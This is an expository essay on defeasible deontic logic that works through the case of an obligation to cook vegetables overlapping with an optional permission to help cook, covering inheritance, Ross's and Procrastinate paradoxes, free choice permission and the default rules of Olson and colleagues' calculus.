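# Obligations that overlap with discretionary permissions in defeasible deontic logic

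## Norms, overlaps and rules with exceptions

Deontic logic is the study of what follows from statements that an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Philosophers apply it to morality and law, and computer scientists use it to write rules for software agents. One of its problems arises when two norms cover some of the same acts but seem to give them different statuses.

Suppose a woman tells her brother, "You must cook vegetables on Monday," and also, "Helping cook in the morning is optional." On Monday morning, he has the chance to help someone cook vegetables. This would count both as cooking vegetables, which he must do, and as helping cook in the morning, which is optional. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) use these two statements as a test case in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* and prove that he does not have to help.

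### The parts of a norm

A norm, as Olson and colleagues use the word, is one agent's judgement of an act in given circumstances. They write it as a list of four items, ⟨A, B, C, D⟩. A is the holder, the person or institution whose judgement it is. B is the act, C the circumstances, and D the status that the holder gives the act. The sister's remarks express two norms:

- ⟨sister, cook vegetables, Monday, obligatory⟩
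- ⟨sister, help cook, morning, optional⟩

Olson and colleagues distinguish the remark from the norm behind it. Her brother can only infer her beliefs from what she has said, and she may say something else next week.

Neither list includes the brother himself, though older accounts do give him a place. In *The Analysis of Norms*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) identifies six components of any norm that someone issues to someone else: its character (ought, may or must not), its content, its condition of application, the authority who issues it, the subjects who receive it, and the occasion. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs act in a shared environment, have never agreed on a list. Santos, Zahn and colleagues report in their survey of the field, *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, that each approach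 has its own set of components, though all include a status, a behaviour and an addressee. The addressee can be left out as long as both norms concern the same brother. If the sister had made helping optional only for her husband, neither man would be under both norms and there would be no overlap to resolve.

Olson and colleagues treat "on Monday" as part of the circumstances, so the obligation applies on Monday morning just as it does later in the day. In ordinary speech, the sister might instead mean a period within which her brother can choose when to cook, just as the traveller in von Wright's example, who has to report to the police within a week, can go today or tomorrow. The brother could then let the morning pass and cook in the evening. The formal treatment does not cover this reading.

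### Obligatory, optional, impermissible

Logicians usually take one status as basic and define the others from it. Let p stand for the statement that the brother does a certain act, ¬p for the statement that he does not, and Obl(p) for "it is obligatory that p". The scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) then runs as follows, with the symbols that Olson and colleagues use:

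- Imp(p), "it is impermissible that p", means Obl(¬p): he is obliged to omit the act.
- Opt(p), "it is optional that p", means ¬Obl(p) ∧ ¬Obl(¬p): he is obliged neither to do it nor to omit it.

Every act falls under exactly one of the three statuses if and only if no act is both obligatory and obligatory to omit.

An act can be optional without being indifferent, although writers on the subject have often conflated the two. Someone who borrows a friend's car may have to return it by noon but need not return it with a full battery, though the friend would prefer that. Similarly, the sister may be very glad of help in the kitchen but leave her brother free to refuse.

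An act is permissible if it is either obligatory or optional. A brother who hears "You may help cook" therefore learns that helping is not impermissible, ¬Imp(p), but not whether he may decline to help. This is a one-sided permission, which allows an act but leaves open whether omitting it is also allowed. "Helping cook is optional" means that helping is neither impermissible nor obligatory, ¬Imp(p) ∧ ¬Obl(p). Olson and colleagues call a norm that makes an act optional a discretionary norm. Two one-sided permissions can together amount to a discretionary norm. The legal philosopher Stephen Munzer, in *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973), imagines an airline with the rules that all passengers may board an hour before departure and that all passengers may abstain from boarding then. He counts these as two rules for convenience, but grants that one could as well read them as a single rule that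 passengers may board or not as they please. Nobody can break either rule, and he sees no conflict between them. Von Wright points out that an authority can permit both doing and omitting the same thing, but cannot forbid both without contradiction.

By 1963, von Wright thought he had made a serious error in writing that a permission is nothing more than the absence of a prohibition. Nobody can list all possible acts, because new skills and institutions keep creating new ones, and an authority will never have considered most of them. He therefore distinguishes weak permission, where no norm forbids the act, from strong permission, where the authority's norms also cover it. Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but not the other way round. An authority can strongly permit an act without having thought of it, since the permission can follow logically from other norms the authority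 has issued.

Munzer draws much the same line between "bare" and "explicit" permissions, and gives a good reason for keeping bare ones out of any account of conflict. Suppose a country has no law about alcoholic drinks and later bans their manufacture. He thinks it would be grotesque to say that the ban conflicts with an earlier rule permitting manufacture, because there was no such rule. Similarly, if the sister in the kitchen example had never mentioned helping, her brother would have had a weak permission to help, and the example would contain one norm instead of two. Her second remark is a strong, discretionary permission.

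### Ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic, the system with which logicians usually compare their own, explains the statuses by means of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be. From the standpoint of a given world w, some worlds are ideal: in them nobody breaks any of the obligations that hold in w. Write wRv for "v is ideal from the standpoint of w". The three statuses then have these truth conditions:

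- Obl(p) is true at w if and only if p is true at every ideal world: for all v, if wRv then p is true at v.
- Imp(p) is true at w if and only if p is false at every ideal world: for all v, if wRv then p is false at v.
- Opt(p) is true at w if and only if p is true at some ideal world and false at another: there is a v with wRv where p is true, and a u with wRu where p is false.

p is permissible if it is true in at least one ideal world. If there are just two ideal worlds, and the brother helps cook in one and reads the newspaper in the other, then helping is optional. If he helped in both, it would be obligatory. Whether helping is optional or obligatory doesn't depend on what he actually does, because people break obligations, so the actual world need not be an ideal one.

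The word "ideal" can mislead, because a world counts as ideal if everything obligatory is done in it, even if it is disappointing in other ways. For example, the brother might oversalt the carrots in such a world. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, calls these worlds "acceptable" and remarks that the more common label is loaded.

The logic has one further assumption, that from every world at least one world is ideal. Without it, "p is true at every ideal world" could hold because there were no ideal worlds, and helping and not helping would both be obligatory. The assumption rules this out, since p would have to be both true and false in the same world. This secures the threefold classification, but it also means that standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicting norms. If the sister says "You must help cook" and later "You cannot help cook", the two remarks cannot both be true for the same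 occasion, and the logic provides no way to determine which takes priority. Olson and colleagues borrow principles from standard deontic logic without basing their own system on possible worlds, and they add machinery for exceptions.

### Three kinds of conflict

Legal theorists commonly hold that two norms conflict only if both apply to the same case and what they lay down for it is incompatible, as Azevedo explains in *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts*. In 1958, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross sorted conflicts by how much of their field of application the two norms share. His classes concern the conditions under which norms apply, and Olson and colleagues rework them to compare acts as well. Act A is narrower than act B, and B is broader than A, if doing A always involves doing B but not the reverse. For example, cooking vegetables is narrower than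 cooking.

In the simplest kind of conflict, which Ross called total-total, both norms concern the same act. Suppose the sister first tells her brother that he has to help cook on Monday, and later forbids him to help with the cooking before noon. Her two instructions make helping cook on Monday morning both obligatory and forbidden.

A total-partial conflict involves a narrower act and a broader one. For example, "You cannot cook on Monday" conflicts in this way with "Helping cook in the morning is optional", because Olson and colleagues treat helping cook as one way of cooking. The prohibition covers every act that the option covers and many others, such as cooking alone.

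The opening example belongs to Ross's last class, in which each norm covers acts that the other does not. The brother can cook vegetables without helping anyone, and he can help cook rice without cooking vegetables. The two norms overlap only in helping to cook vegetables. The circumstances in which they apply also overlap only partly. On Monday afternoon only the obligation applies, on Tuesday morning only the option applies, and on Monday morning both apply.

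Azevedo illustrates partial overlap with two traffic rules that overlap only in their conditions. One requires a moving vehicle to stop at a stop sign, and the other forbids a moving vehicle to stop near a government institution. A driver can obey both rules except where there is a stop sign near a government institution. Some theorists conclude that such rules do not conflict until a driver reaches such a place. Azevedo disagrees because anyone who reads the two rules can conceive of the combined case beforehand. On her view, the driver's arrival makes the conflict occur but is not needed to identify it.

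The meaning of "incompatible" is less obvious when one of the norms is a permission. If one norm requires an act and another forbids it, the agent must violate one of them. If one norm permits an act and another forbids it, the agent can comply with both by not doing it. Santos and colleagues report that some researchers therefore use "conflict" only for a requirement against a prohibition, and call a clash between a permission and a prohibition a mere inconsistency. Similarly, if one norm makes an act obligatory and another makes it optional, an agent who does it violates neither. But no act can be both obligatory and optional if the threefold classification is right. Whether the brother can comply with both norms is therefore a separate question from whether both can hold. A "true conflict" is a set of norms that cannot all hold together, given what is possible in the circumstances.

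### Conclusions that admit exceptions

In ordinary deduction a conclusion, once proved, stays proved however many premises one adds. Much everyday reasoning is different. People draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when they learn of an exception, and logicians call such conclusions defeasible. Olson and colleagues build on the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, where a rule has three parts:

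Prerequisite : Justification / Consequent

The rule "It is Monday : the sister is at home / the sister cooks dinner" consists of a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent, in that order. To apply it, the brother must know that it is Monday. The justification only has to be consistent with what he believes, so he need not check that she is at home as long as nothing he believes implies that she is away. If both conditions hold, he adds the consequent to his beliefs and expects her to cook. If he had also known that she was travelling, the rule would not have applied. In symbols, for a body of beliefs T and a rule P : J / C, one adds C to T when T proves P and T does not prove ¬J.

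Applying such rules until no more of them apply produces an extension of the original beliefs, and there can be more than one. The textbook case is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. One default is that Quakers are pacifists and another is that Republicans are not, so whichever rule a reasoner applies first blocks the other. Some systems avoid this by fixing in advance which rule is applied first. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) instead represents clashes as arguments that attack one another.

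Lawyers traditionally use three principles to decide which norm takes precedence, and designers of multi-agent systems have adopted them. *Lex specialis* gives precedence to the more specific norm, *lex posterior* to the more recent one, and *lex superior* to the one from the higher authority. Programs typically apply these principles one after another until no conflicts remain. The principles can give different results. For example, when a broad norm is issued after a narrow one, *lex specialis* gives precedence to the narrow norm and *lex posterior* to the broad one.

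None of the three criteria settles which of the sister's two remarks takes priority, because neither act is narrower than the other, the same person made both remarks, and we can't tell from the story which she made first.

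## Working out what a norm implies for broader and narrower acts

A brother who has to cook vegetables has to cook. The step is so small that people rarely notice it, but anyone who compares two norms about different acts needs many such steps, to find out what each norm implies for the acts they share. Logicians call the principle behind this one inheritance. If doing p always involves doing q, then an obligation to do p brings with it an obligation to do q:

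If ⊢ p → q, then ⊢ Obl(p) → Obl(q).

The sign ⊢ marks what one can prove, and p → q means "if p, then q".

### Obligation passes up

The rule follows from the definition of obligation in terms of ideal worlds. If Obl(p) is true at a world w, then p is true at every world that is ideal from the standpoint of w. Because p → q is provable, it is true at every world, so q is also true at each of those ideal worlds. Therefore, Obl(q) is true at w.

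The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a shorter proof that doesn't use possible worlds. It relies on two principles of standard deontic logic. The first is that whatever can be proved is obligatory. The second is that if a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part. Given a proof of p → q, the first principle gives Obl(p → q), and the second then gives Obl(p) → Obl(q).

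The conditional has to hold in every world, not just this one. Suppose the brother happens to sing whenever he cooks. He may still cook in silence in some ideal world, so having to cook does not mean having to sing. "Whoever cooks vegetables cooks" is safer, though it depends on what the words mean, not on logic alone. Olson and colleagues therefore supply such links between acts as background knowledge. Their example of inheritance is a rule that cyclists must wear a helmet. Wearing a helmet is a way of wearing head protection, so cyclists must wear head protection. They must also wear it at night, because cycling at night is still cycling.

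An obligation to perform an act does not imply an obligation to perform a narrower one. For example, the brother might roast carrots in one of two ideal worlds and boil rice in the other. Cooking is obligatory because he cooks in both, but cooking vegetables is not, because he does that in only one. As Olson and colleagues point out, any kind of cooking will satisfy the obligation.

"You must cook" does not determine the status of the narrower act of cooking vegetables. With these two worlds, that act is optional. It would be impermissible if he boiled rice in both, and obligatory if he roasted carrots in both.

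### Prohibitions and options

Prohibitions go the other way. Let a be an act narrower than p, so that a → p. The proof takes four steps:

1. Whoever does not do p does not do a: ¬p → ¬a.
2. Suppose p is impermissible. By definition, this means Obl(¬p).
3. Inheritance, applied to the conditional in step 1, gives Obl(¬a).
4. By definition again, a is impermissible.

A prohibition on a broad act extends to every narrower one, because omitting the broad act involves omitting all of them. A brother who does no cooking cooks no vegetables either, so "You cannot cook" rules out cooking vegetables, peppers or anything else. A prohibition on a narrow act does not extend to the broader one. If he boils rice and cooks nothing else in every ideal world, cooking vegetables is impermissible, but cooking is obligatory.

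A discretionary norm makes an act p optional, which means that p is neither obligatory nor impermissible. It follows that any narrower act a is also not obligatory, and that any broader act q is also not impermissible.

- If a were obligatory, p would be obligatory by inheritance. But p is optional, so a is not obligatory.
- If q were impermissible, p would be impermissible, because prohibition passes down. But p is optional, so q is not impermissible.

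So when the sister says "Helping cook is optional", it follows that her brother does not have to help cook vegetables, but not that he may help cook them. She might want to cook the vegetables alone, in which case he helps with the rice in some ideal worlds, does not cook in others, and helps with the vegetables in none. It also follows that cooking is not forbidden, since helping cook is one way of cooking. Cooking could still be obligatory if he helps her in some ideal worlds and cooks alone in all the others.

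The full set of results is as follows. "Open" means that the act could have any of the three statuses.

| If an act is ... | every broader act is ... | every narrower act is ... |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory | obligatory | open |
| impermissible | open | impermissible |
| optional | not impermissible | not obligatory |
| permissible (one-sided permission) | not impermissible | open |

### Posting the letter or burning it

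All of this depends on inheritance, which philosophers have disputed since 1941, when Alf Ross published a puzzle about a man who is obliged to post a letter. If the man posts it, then it is true that he posts it or burns it, since "p or q" is true whenever p is. By inheritance, he is therefore also obliged to post the letter or burn it. He could fulfil this second obligation by burning the letter, even though doing so would violate the first.

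In terms of ideal worlds, burning the letter remains impermissible, because the man posts it in every ideal world and burns it in none. If he burns it, he fulfils the derived obligation but breaks the original one, so anyone who considers both knows that he should post it. Defenders of inheritance conclude that the derived sentence is true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two versions of this reply. Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971) attribute the paradox to an elementary confusion. Castañeda (1981) attributes it to the way people talk, since nobody who knew that the man ought to post the letter would say merely that he ought to post it or burn it.

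One reason to believe them is that the oddness disappears when the broader act is described without the word "or". A man who has to post a letter lying on his desk has to get it out of the house. This sounds true, even though throwing it into a river would also get it out of the house. The broader acts in the kitchen example, such as cooking and helping, are of this ordinary kind. Olson and colleagues' formal language has no way of joining two acts with "or" inside a norm, so "post or burn" could enter it only if someone added it to the list of acts under its own name.

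Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) arises from "and" instead. Jones has to help Smith, who has been robbed. If one writes this as an obligation that Jones help Smith and that Smith have been robbed, inheritance makes the robbery obligatory. Castañeda and others answer that the obligation is conditional: given that someone has robbed Smith, Jones has to help him. The four-part norms that Olson and colleagues use already have this conditional form, because they state the circumstances separately from the act. The robbery is one of the circumstances, so inheritance doesn't make it obligatory.

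### Professor Procrastinate

A case from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) is harder to explain away. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. In the version told in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), Procrastinate is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and the book would go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome. So it seems that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept.

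Accepting and writing is a narrower act than accepting, so inheritance implies that if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. Standard deontic logic does not allow this alongside an obligation not to accept, so we must reject the judgement that he ought to accept and write, the judgement that he ought not to accept, or inheritance.

Jackson and Pargetter keep both judgements. On their view, called actualism, whether an agent ought to do an act depends on what would actually happen if he did it. He ought to do p if the nearest world where he does p is better than the nearest world where he does not. The nearest world is the one that differs least from the actual world. In the nearest world where Procrastinate accepts, he writes nothing, so declining is better. But the nearest world where he accepts and writes is better than any world where he omits either. He therefore ought to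 accept and write, and he ought not to accept.

It looks as if he cannot do everything he ought to, and Jackson and Pargetter agree that no ethical theory should have that consequence. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer. He ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason for declining would no longer hold. He is able to accept and write, so he is able to do everything he ought to.

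Expected values can give the same two verdicts. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes, 5 if he declines, and 0 if he accepts and does not write, and that the probability of his writing if he accepts is one in ten. Accepting then has an expected value of 1, compared with 5 for declining. Accepting and writing is worth 10, more than anything else he could do. If he ought to do something exactly when it has a higher expected value than the alternatives, he ought to accept and write, but it is false that he ought to accept.

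### What goes if inheritance goes

Every entry in the table except "open" depends on inheritance, so rejecting inheritance means giving up more than one rule. The Procrastinate case is already a counterexample to the rule for prohibitions, since he is forbidden to accept but obliged to accept and write.

Options are affected in the same way. Suppose that if the brother helped cook at all, he would only rinse the rice, which would make dinner neither better nor worse. On the actualist account he is then obliged neither to help nor to stay away, so helping is optional. Suppose also that dinner would be much better if he helped with the vegetables. The nearest world where he does so is then better than the nearest where he does not, so he ought to help cook vegetables. An option over the broad act would no longer remove an obligation to do the narrower one. The sister could tell him that helping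 cook was optional, and he might still have to help with the vegetables. Olson and colleagues' conclusion that he does not have to would need another argument.

### Replies on behalf of inheritance

Ordinary speech also provides evidence for inheritance. Blumberg and Hawthorne's *Inheritance* gives the example "He has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept," which sounds contradictory in either order. If inheritance is valid, the sentence sounds contradictory because it can never be true. Actualists and those who go by expected value count both halves as true in Procrastinate's situation, so they have to explain why the sentence still sounds contradictory. Blumberg and Hawthorne quote Fabrizio Cariani, who rejects inheritance, as conceding that its critics have said little about such sentences.

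Defenders of inheritance instead have to explain why "He ought to accept" sounds false on its own. Most of them hold that the two "ought" sentences concern different sets of possibilities, or rank them differently. Von Fintel (2012), in *The best we can (expect to) get?*, defends the classic analysis, on which "ought" is about the best worlds among those under consideration. According to Blumberg and Hawthorne, he suggests that people who assess "He ought to accept" leave out the worlds where Procrastinate accepts and writes, so the best remaining worlds are ones where Procrastinate declines. The contradictory-sounding sentence is still false because speakers rarely change the set of possibilities halfway through a sentence. Similarly, "It's raining, but it's not raining" sounds absurd even if the speaker and a friend on the phone are in different cities.

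Blumberg and Hawthorne doubt that people leave those worlds out, because the story explicitly includes the possibility that he writes the review, however unlikely that is. They also change the story so that he is quite likely to write it, but if he accepts and fails to, several universities will close and thousands of academics will lose their jobs. "He ought to accept" still sounds false to them, although nobody could now ignore the good outcome as too improbable. Bronfman and Dowell (2018) think that the ranking of worlds changes, not the set. Blumberg and Hawthorne object that "He ought to do something other than accept and write" should then have a true reading, and they cannot hear one.

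Blumberg and Hawthorne's own account keeps inheritance and ties "ought" to the agent's options. At the moment of the invitation, Procrastinate has a short list of two options, to accept or to decline. Over a longer period he has a long list of three: accept and write, accept and not write, or decline. "He ought to do p" is true if the best options, roughly those with the highest expected value, all involve p. The sentence also presupposes that each option settles whether he does p. "He ought to accept and write" fails this condition on the short list, because accepting leaves open whether he writes. Listeners therefore switch to the long list, where accepting and writing is best, and the sentence sounds true. "He ought to accept" meets the condition on either list. Blumberg and Hawthorne think that listeners consider what is in the agent's immediate control unless something directs them elsewhere,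 so here they use the short list. Declining is the best option on that list, so the sentence sounds false.

If this is right, such sentences should improve when the agent can settle everything at once. Blumberg and Hawthorne test this with a game show example. Alex has to push red or blue, and a minute later white or black. Red pays $1,000 whatever comes next. Blue pays $1,100 if black follows and nothing if white does, but Alex does not know the payoffs. "Alex ought to push blue first" sounds wrong, and blue pays only $550 on average if the second push is equally likely to be white or black. But if Alex can make both pushes at the same time, one with each hand, "Alex ought to push blue with his left hand" sounds true. Inheritance holds in both versions, provided one keeps to a single list of options. The support for the prediction is limited, because the judgements come only from Blumberg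 and Hawthorne themselves and, for a similar pair of cases about treaties, some informants.

Cariani proposed a rival explanation in 2013, in which inheritance fails. For "ought p" to be true, he requires, among other things, that every way of doing p meet some standard of acceptability. Accepting and not writing falls below that standard, so it is false that Procrastinate ought to accept. Blumberg and Hawthorne object with the example of a menu of beef, chicken, prawns and tofu on which the chicken and prawns are poisoned. A diner ought not to order the chicken. But one way of not ordering it is to order the prawns, which is unacceptable, so Cariani's condition makes it false that the diner ought not to order the chicken. This is a serious defect, because most prohibitions leave some bad way of complying with them.

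There is a further reason to keep inheritance for norms like the sister's. Procrastinate's case is about what would be best, given how he is likely to behave later. Someone who issues a requirement is not usually predicting how the other person will behave. If the editor had told him "You must accept and write the review", he could hardly decline and say that nobody had told him to accept.

### Restricting inheritance

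Some logicians restrict inheritance for a different reason, which is that obligations can conflict. Suppose the sister says that her brother must help cook and also that he must not. If two obligations always combine into one, he is obliged both to help and not to help. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so by inheritance he is obliged to do everything, including selling the house. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

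Lou Goble's remedy, as Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, describe it, is to let an obligation pass up only if the act is also permissible. Writing Per(p) for ¬Imp(p), his rule is:

If ⊢ p → q, then ⊢ Per(p) → (Obl(p) → Obl(q)).

Being obliged both to help and not to help no longer has absurd consequences, because doing both is not permissible. However, the restriction still allows the inference in Ross's letter example from an obligation to post the letter to an obligation to post it or burn it, because posting it is permissible.

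Under Goble's rule, an option also rules out any narrower obligation that does not conflict with a prohibition. Suppose that helping cook is optional for the brother, but that he has to help cook vegetables. If helping with the vegetables were also permissible, the rule would imply that he has to help cook, which contradicts the option. So he is obliged to help with the vegetables only if he is also forbidden to.

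The rule's weakness is that the user has to supply the permissions. Goble's logics do not derive "He must cook" from "He must cook vegetables" unless the user adds that cooking vegetables is permissible. Strasser and colleagues object that these logics leave the user to work out which permissions are safe to add. In a large set of norms, a conflict may be hard to see, and adding the wrong permission brings the explosion back.

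They replace this manual work with an adaptive logic, which interprets a set of obligations as having as little conflict as possible. Inheritance applies by default and fails only where an obligation turns out to be in conflict. If the premises contain no conflict, the conclusions are exactly those of standard deontic logic. The sister's two original remarks don't conflict, since the brother can cook vegetables without helping anyone in one ideal world and help her cook them in another. The table therefore still holds for those remarks. Olson and colleagues also draw inherited conclusions by default, but in their calculus, later statements defeat those conclusions.

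### Whether permission passes down

The table leaves the narrower acts open when an act is merely permissible. If the sister says "You may help cook", there is an ideal world where her brother helps, but he may be helping with the rice there, and there may be none where he helps with the vegetables. Most people would hear more in her remark than that. Von Wright observed that if he tells somebody "You may work or relax", he normally gives permission to work and also permission to relax. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, write the principle behind this remark as follows:

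Per(p ∨ q) → Per(p) ∧ Per(q)

The sign ∨ stands for "or". Philosophers call this free choice permission, because the listener is free to choose between the two. Working is narrower than working or relaxing, so the principle extends permission from a broader act to a narrower one. It may also explain part of the discomfort about Ross's letter. Whatever is obligatory is permissible, so a listener who reasons by free choice will infer "He may burn it" from "He must post it or burn it".

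Standard deontic logic does not contain the principle, and adding it has drastic results. Let s mean that a guest orders soup and n that he does not pay the bill.

1. If s, then s ∨ n, by ordinary logic.
2. So if s is permissible, s ∨ n is permissible, because permission passes up.
3. If s ∨ n is permissible, then n is permissible, by free choice.
4. So if the guest may order soup, he may leave the bill unpaid.

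Nothing in the proof depends on what n is. A single permission makes everything permissible, and nothing is obligatory any more.

Giving up step 2 is not enough. Ordering a meal is logically equivalent to either ordering it and paying or ordering it and not paying. If equivalent statements can replace each other, permission to order a meal is permission to do one or the other, and by free choice the guest may order and not pay. Some logicians reject the replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a semantics by Kit Fine in which an obligation to do p can differ from an obligation to do either p with q or p without q, although the two descriptions are true in exactly the same worlds. Governatori and Rotolo keep the replacement, because without it one could no longer derive that "You must do p or q" and "You must do neither" are incompatible.

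This approach restricts the free choice principle itself, which needs restricting anyway, as a counterexample shows. At a dinner, etiquette permits guests to eat or talk but forbids talking while eating. Under the unrestricted principle, each guest may eat and may talk. Once a guest starts eating, talking is both permitted and forbidden for that guest.

An obvious repair is to pass the permission down only to acts that are not forbidden. But if "permissible" just means "not forbidden", this achieves nothing: from the assumption that neither act is forbidden, one concludes that neither act is forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo therefore apply free choice to strong permission, which comes from an explicit norm, and use weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, as the condition. They write the two as P<sub>s</sub> and P<sub>w</sub>:

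- P<sub>s</sub>(p ∨ q) ∧ Obl(¬p) → P<sub>s</sub>(q). If a norm permits p or q, and p is forbidden, then q is strongly permitted.
- P<sub>s</sub>(p ∨ q) ∧ P<sub>w</sub>(p) ∧ P<sub>w</sub>(q) → P<sub>s</sub>(p) ∧ P<sub>s</sub>(q). If a norm permits p or q, and neither is forbidden, then each is strongly permitted.

A guest who is eating is forbidden to talk, so the permission allows him only to eat. The restaurant example also gives the right result. Governatori and Rotolo also have a version of the rule for cases where one obligation implicitly rules out an act. An obligation to pay rules out ordering without paying, so permission to order a meal extends only to ordering and paying.

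Governatori and Rotolo argue against dropping free choice altogether, even if that would be simpler, because other rules depend on the individual permissions. In their example, an online shop lets a customer whose clothes do not fit either exchange them or keep them and take a refund of 10, but not both. A customer who is entitled to an exchange and chooses it must return the item in its original packaging. To apply this rule, one must first conclude that she may exchange the item, but the shop's policy directly states only that she may exchange it or take the refund. Since choosing the exchange rules out the refund, the restricted principle allows one to derive the permission to exchange.

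Combined with the rule that permission passes up, the restriction erases the distinction between weak and strong permission. Suppose the sister explicitly permits her brother to help cook, and nobody has forbidden him to whistle. If strong permission passed up, he would have explicit permission to help or whistle, and by restricted free choice he would have explicit permission to whistle. Nothing forbidden becomes permissible this way, but every weak permission becomes a strong one. Two of the six systems that Governatori and Rotolo construct have this result, and the other four omit the upward rule. Because Governatori and Rotolo treat strong permission as independent of obligation, one can drop the rule for strong permission and still let obligations pass up.

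Using restricted free choice together with the table, we can infer more from the sister's "Helping cook is optional". Helping cook means helping cook either vegetables or something else. If she has forbidden neither, her brother has explicit permission to help cook the vegetables. He does not have to, because "not obligatory" passes from the broader act to the narrower one, so helping cook vegetables is optional too. If she has forbidden him to touch the vegetables, he may help only with the rest.

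## Deciding what holds where the two norms overlap

Helping cook vegetables is narrower than either act the sister mentioned. To find out whether her brother has to do it, we need to combine what her two remarks imply about it and check whether either remark cancels part of the other. Olson and colleagues do this with the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus (DDIC), a set of rules for inferring what someone now believes from everything they have said so far.

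### Statements and beliefs

Olson and colleagues use different symbols for norms someone has stated and norms someone believes. Öbl(b, φ, t), with two dots, means that at time t the sister said that act b was obligatory in circumstances φ. Obl(b, φ, t) means that at time t she believed it. Ïmp and Imp differ in the same way, as do Öpt and Opt.

A reasonable inference from a norm can differ from what the person who stated it wants. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of a woman called Karli who says, "Do not share my medical records." It is reasonable to infer that she does not want her mother to hear about her prescriptions, but she may not mind her mother knowing and may never have mentioned the exception.

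Statements can also be negative. "You don't have to cook" becomes ¬Öbl(cook), which leaves open whether cooking is optional or impermissible. Two definitions connect the statuses of stated norms:

- D1a: Öpt(b, φ, t) ↔ ¬Öbl(b, φ, t) ∧ ¬Ïmp(b, φ, t)
- D1b: Öbl(b, φ, t) → ¬Ïmp(b, φ, t)

So if the sister says that an act is optional, she counts as saying that it is neither obligatory nor impermissible. Definitions D1c and D1d are the same except that they concern beliefs.

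### Four default rules

Four default rules, R1 to R4, lead from statements to beliefs. They are the inheritance principles for obligations, prohibitions and options, with exceptions added. Leaving out circumstances and times for the moment, and using the format "prerequisite : justification / consequent", they are:

- R1: Öbl(b), b → c : Öbl(z) for every z with b → z / Obl(c)
- R2: ¬Ïmp(b), b → c : ¬Ïmp(z) for every z with b → z / ¬Imp(c)
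- R3: Ïmp(c), b → c : Ïmp(z) for every z with z → b or b → z → c / Imp(b)
- R4: ¬Öbl(c), b → c : ¬Öbl(z) for every z with z → b or b → z → c / ¬Obl(b)

Every act implies itself, so z can also be b, and in R3 and R4 it can be c. The rules apply only in circumstances that the original statement covers. A statement defeats an inference only if it also covers those circumstances and is no earlier than the original statement.

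R1 and R2 lead from an act to broader ones, and only a statement about the same act or a broader one can defeat them. In the example of the cyclists who must wear a helmet, Olson (2025) points out in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that a later "Do not wear anything on your head" would defeat the inference that they must wear head protection. "Do not wear a red helmet" would not, because they can wear a helmet of another colour.

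R3 and R4 are used to infer the status of an act b from that of a broader act c. A statement defeats them if it concerns b, an act narrower than b, or an act broader than b but narrower than c. If the sister says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables", her second remark implies that helping cook vegetables is not impermissible. This defeats R3 for that act, and R1 makes the act obligatory. Cooking peppers remains impermissible, at least when her brother is not helping her.

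If she makes these two remarks in the opposite order, "Do not cook vegetables" comes second. It implies that cooking vegetables is not obligatory, and cooking vegetables is a broader act than helping cook them, so R1 no longer yields any obligation from the earlier remark. The brother should infer that she has changed her mind and wants him to take no part in cooking the vegetables.

One applies D1a and D1b before the four defaults, so that everything a statement implies about the status of its own act is available as a possible defeater, and applies D1c and D1d last. Olson assumes that nobody makes two inconsistent statements at the same moment, and that the background knowledge is consistent and contains no cycles of broader and narrower acts. Then any set of statements has just one extension, whereas the example of Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, has more than one. The checks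 could still go on forever if an act had infinitely many broader acts, so a working program has to limit the checks.

The formulas above follow Olson's thesis, which corrects the justifications in the 2024 paper. In that paper, the justification of R1 was a single conjunction of Öbl(z), b → z, and the conditions on circumstances and times. Because a conjunction is false if any part of it is false, the original R1, taken literally, would fail whenever the sister had said that some act, no matter which, was not obligatory. For example, "Helping cook is optional" would cancel the duty to cook vegetables. In the corrected version, b → z and the other conditions only determine which statements one has to check.

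### The proof, line by line

Theorem 11 in the 2024 paper is about an obligation and a discretionary norm that overlap. Let t₁ be the time at which the sister says "You must cook vegetables on Monday", t₂ the time at which she says "Helping cook in the morning is optional", and n the present. Either remark may come first. The proof has four lines:

1. Öbl(cook vegetables, Monday, t₁). The sister has said this.
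2. Öpt(help cook, morning, t₂). She has said this too.
3. ¬Öbl(help cook, morning, t₂). This follows from line 2 by D1a.
4. ¬Obl(help cook vegetables, Monday morning, n). This follows from line 3 by R4, because whoever helps cook vegetables helps cook, and Monday morning is a morning.

Line 4 does not depend on line 1. The obligation matters only because it might defeat the step from line 3 to line 4, so we need to check that it does not.

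R4 leads here from helping cook down to helping cook vegetables. To defeat it, the sister would have to say that some act on this path was obligatory. Cooking vegetables is not on the path. It is broader than helping cook vegetables, but it does not lie between that act and helping cook, because the brother can cook vegetables alone. So the obligation to cook vegetables does not defeat R4, even if the sister states it after the option. If she states it before, it could not defeat R4 anyway, because only statements made at t₂ or later can.

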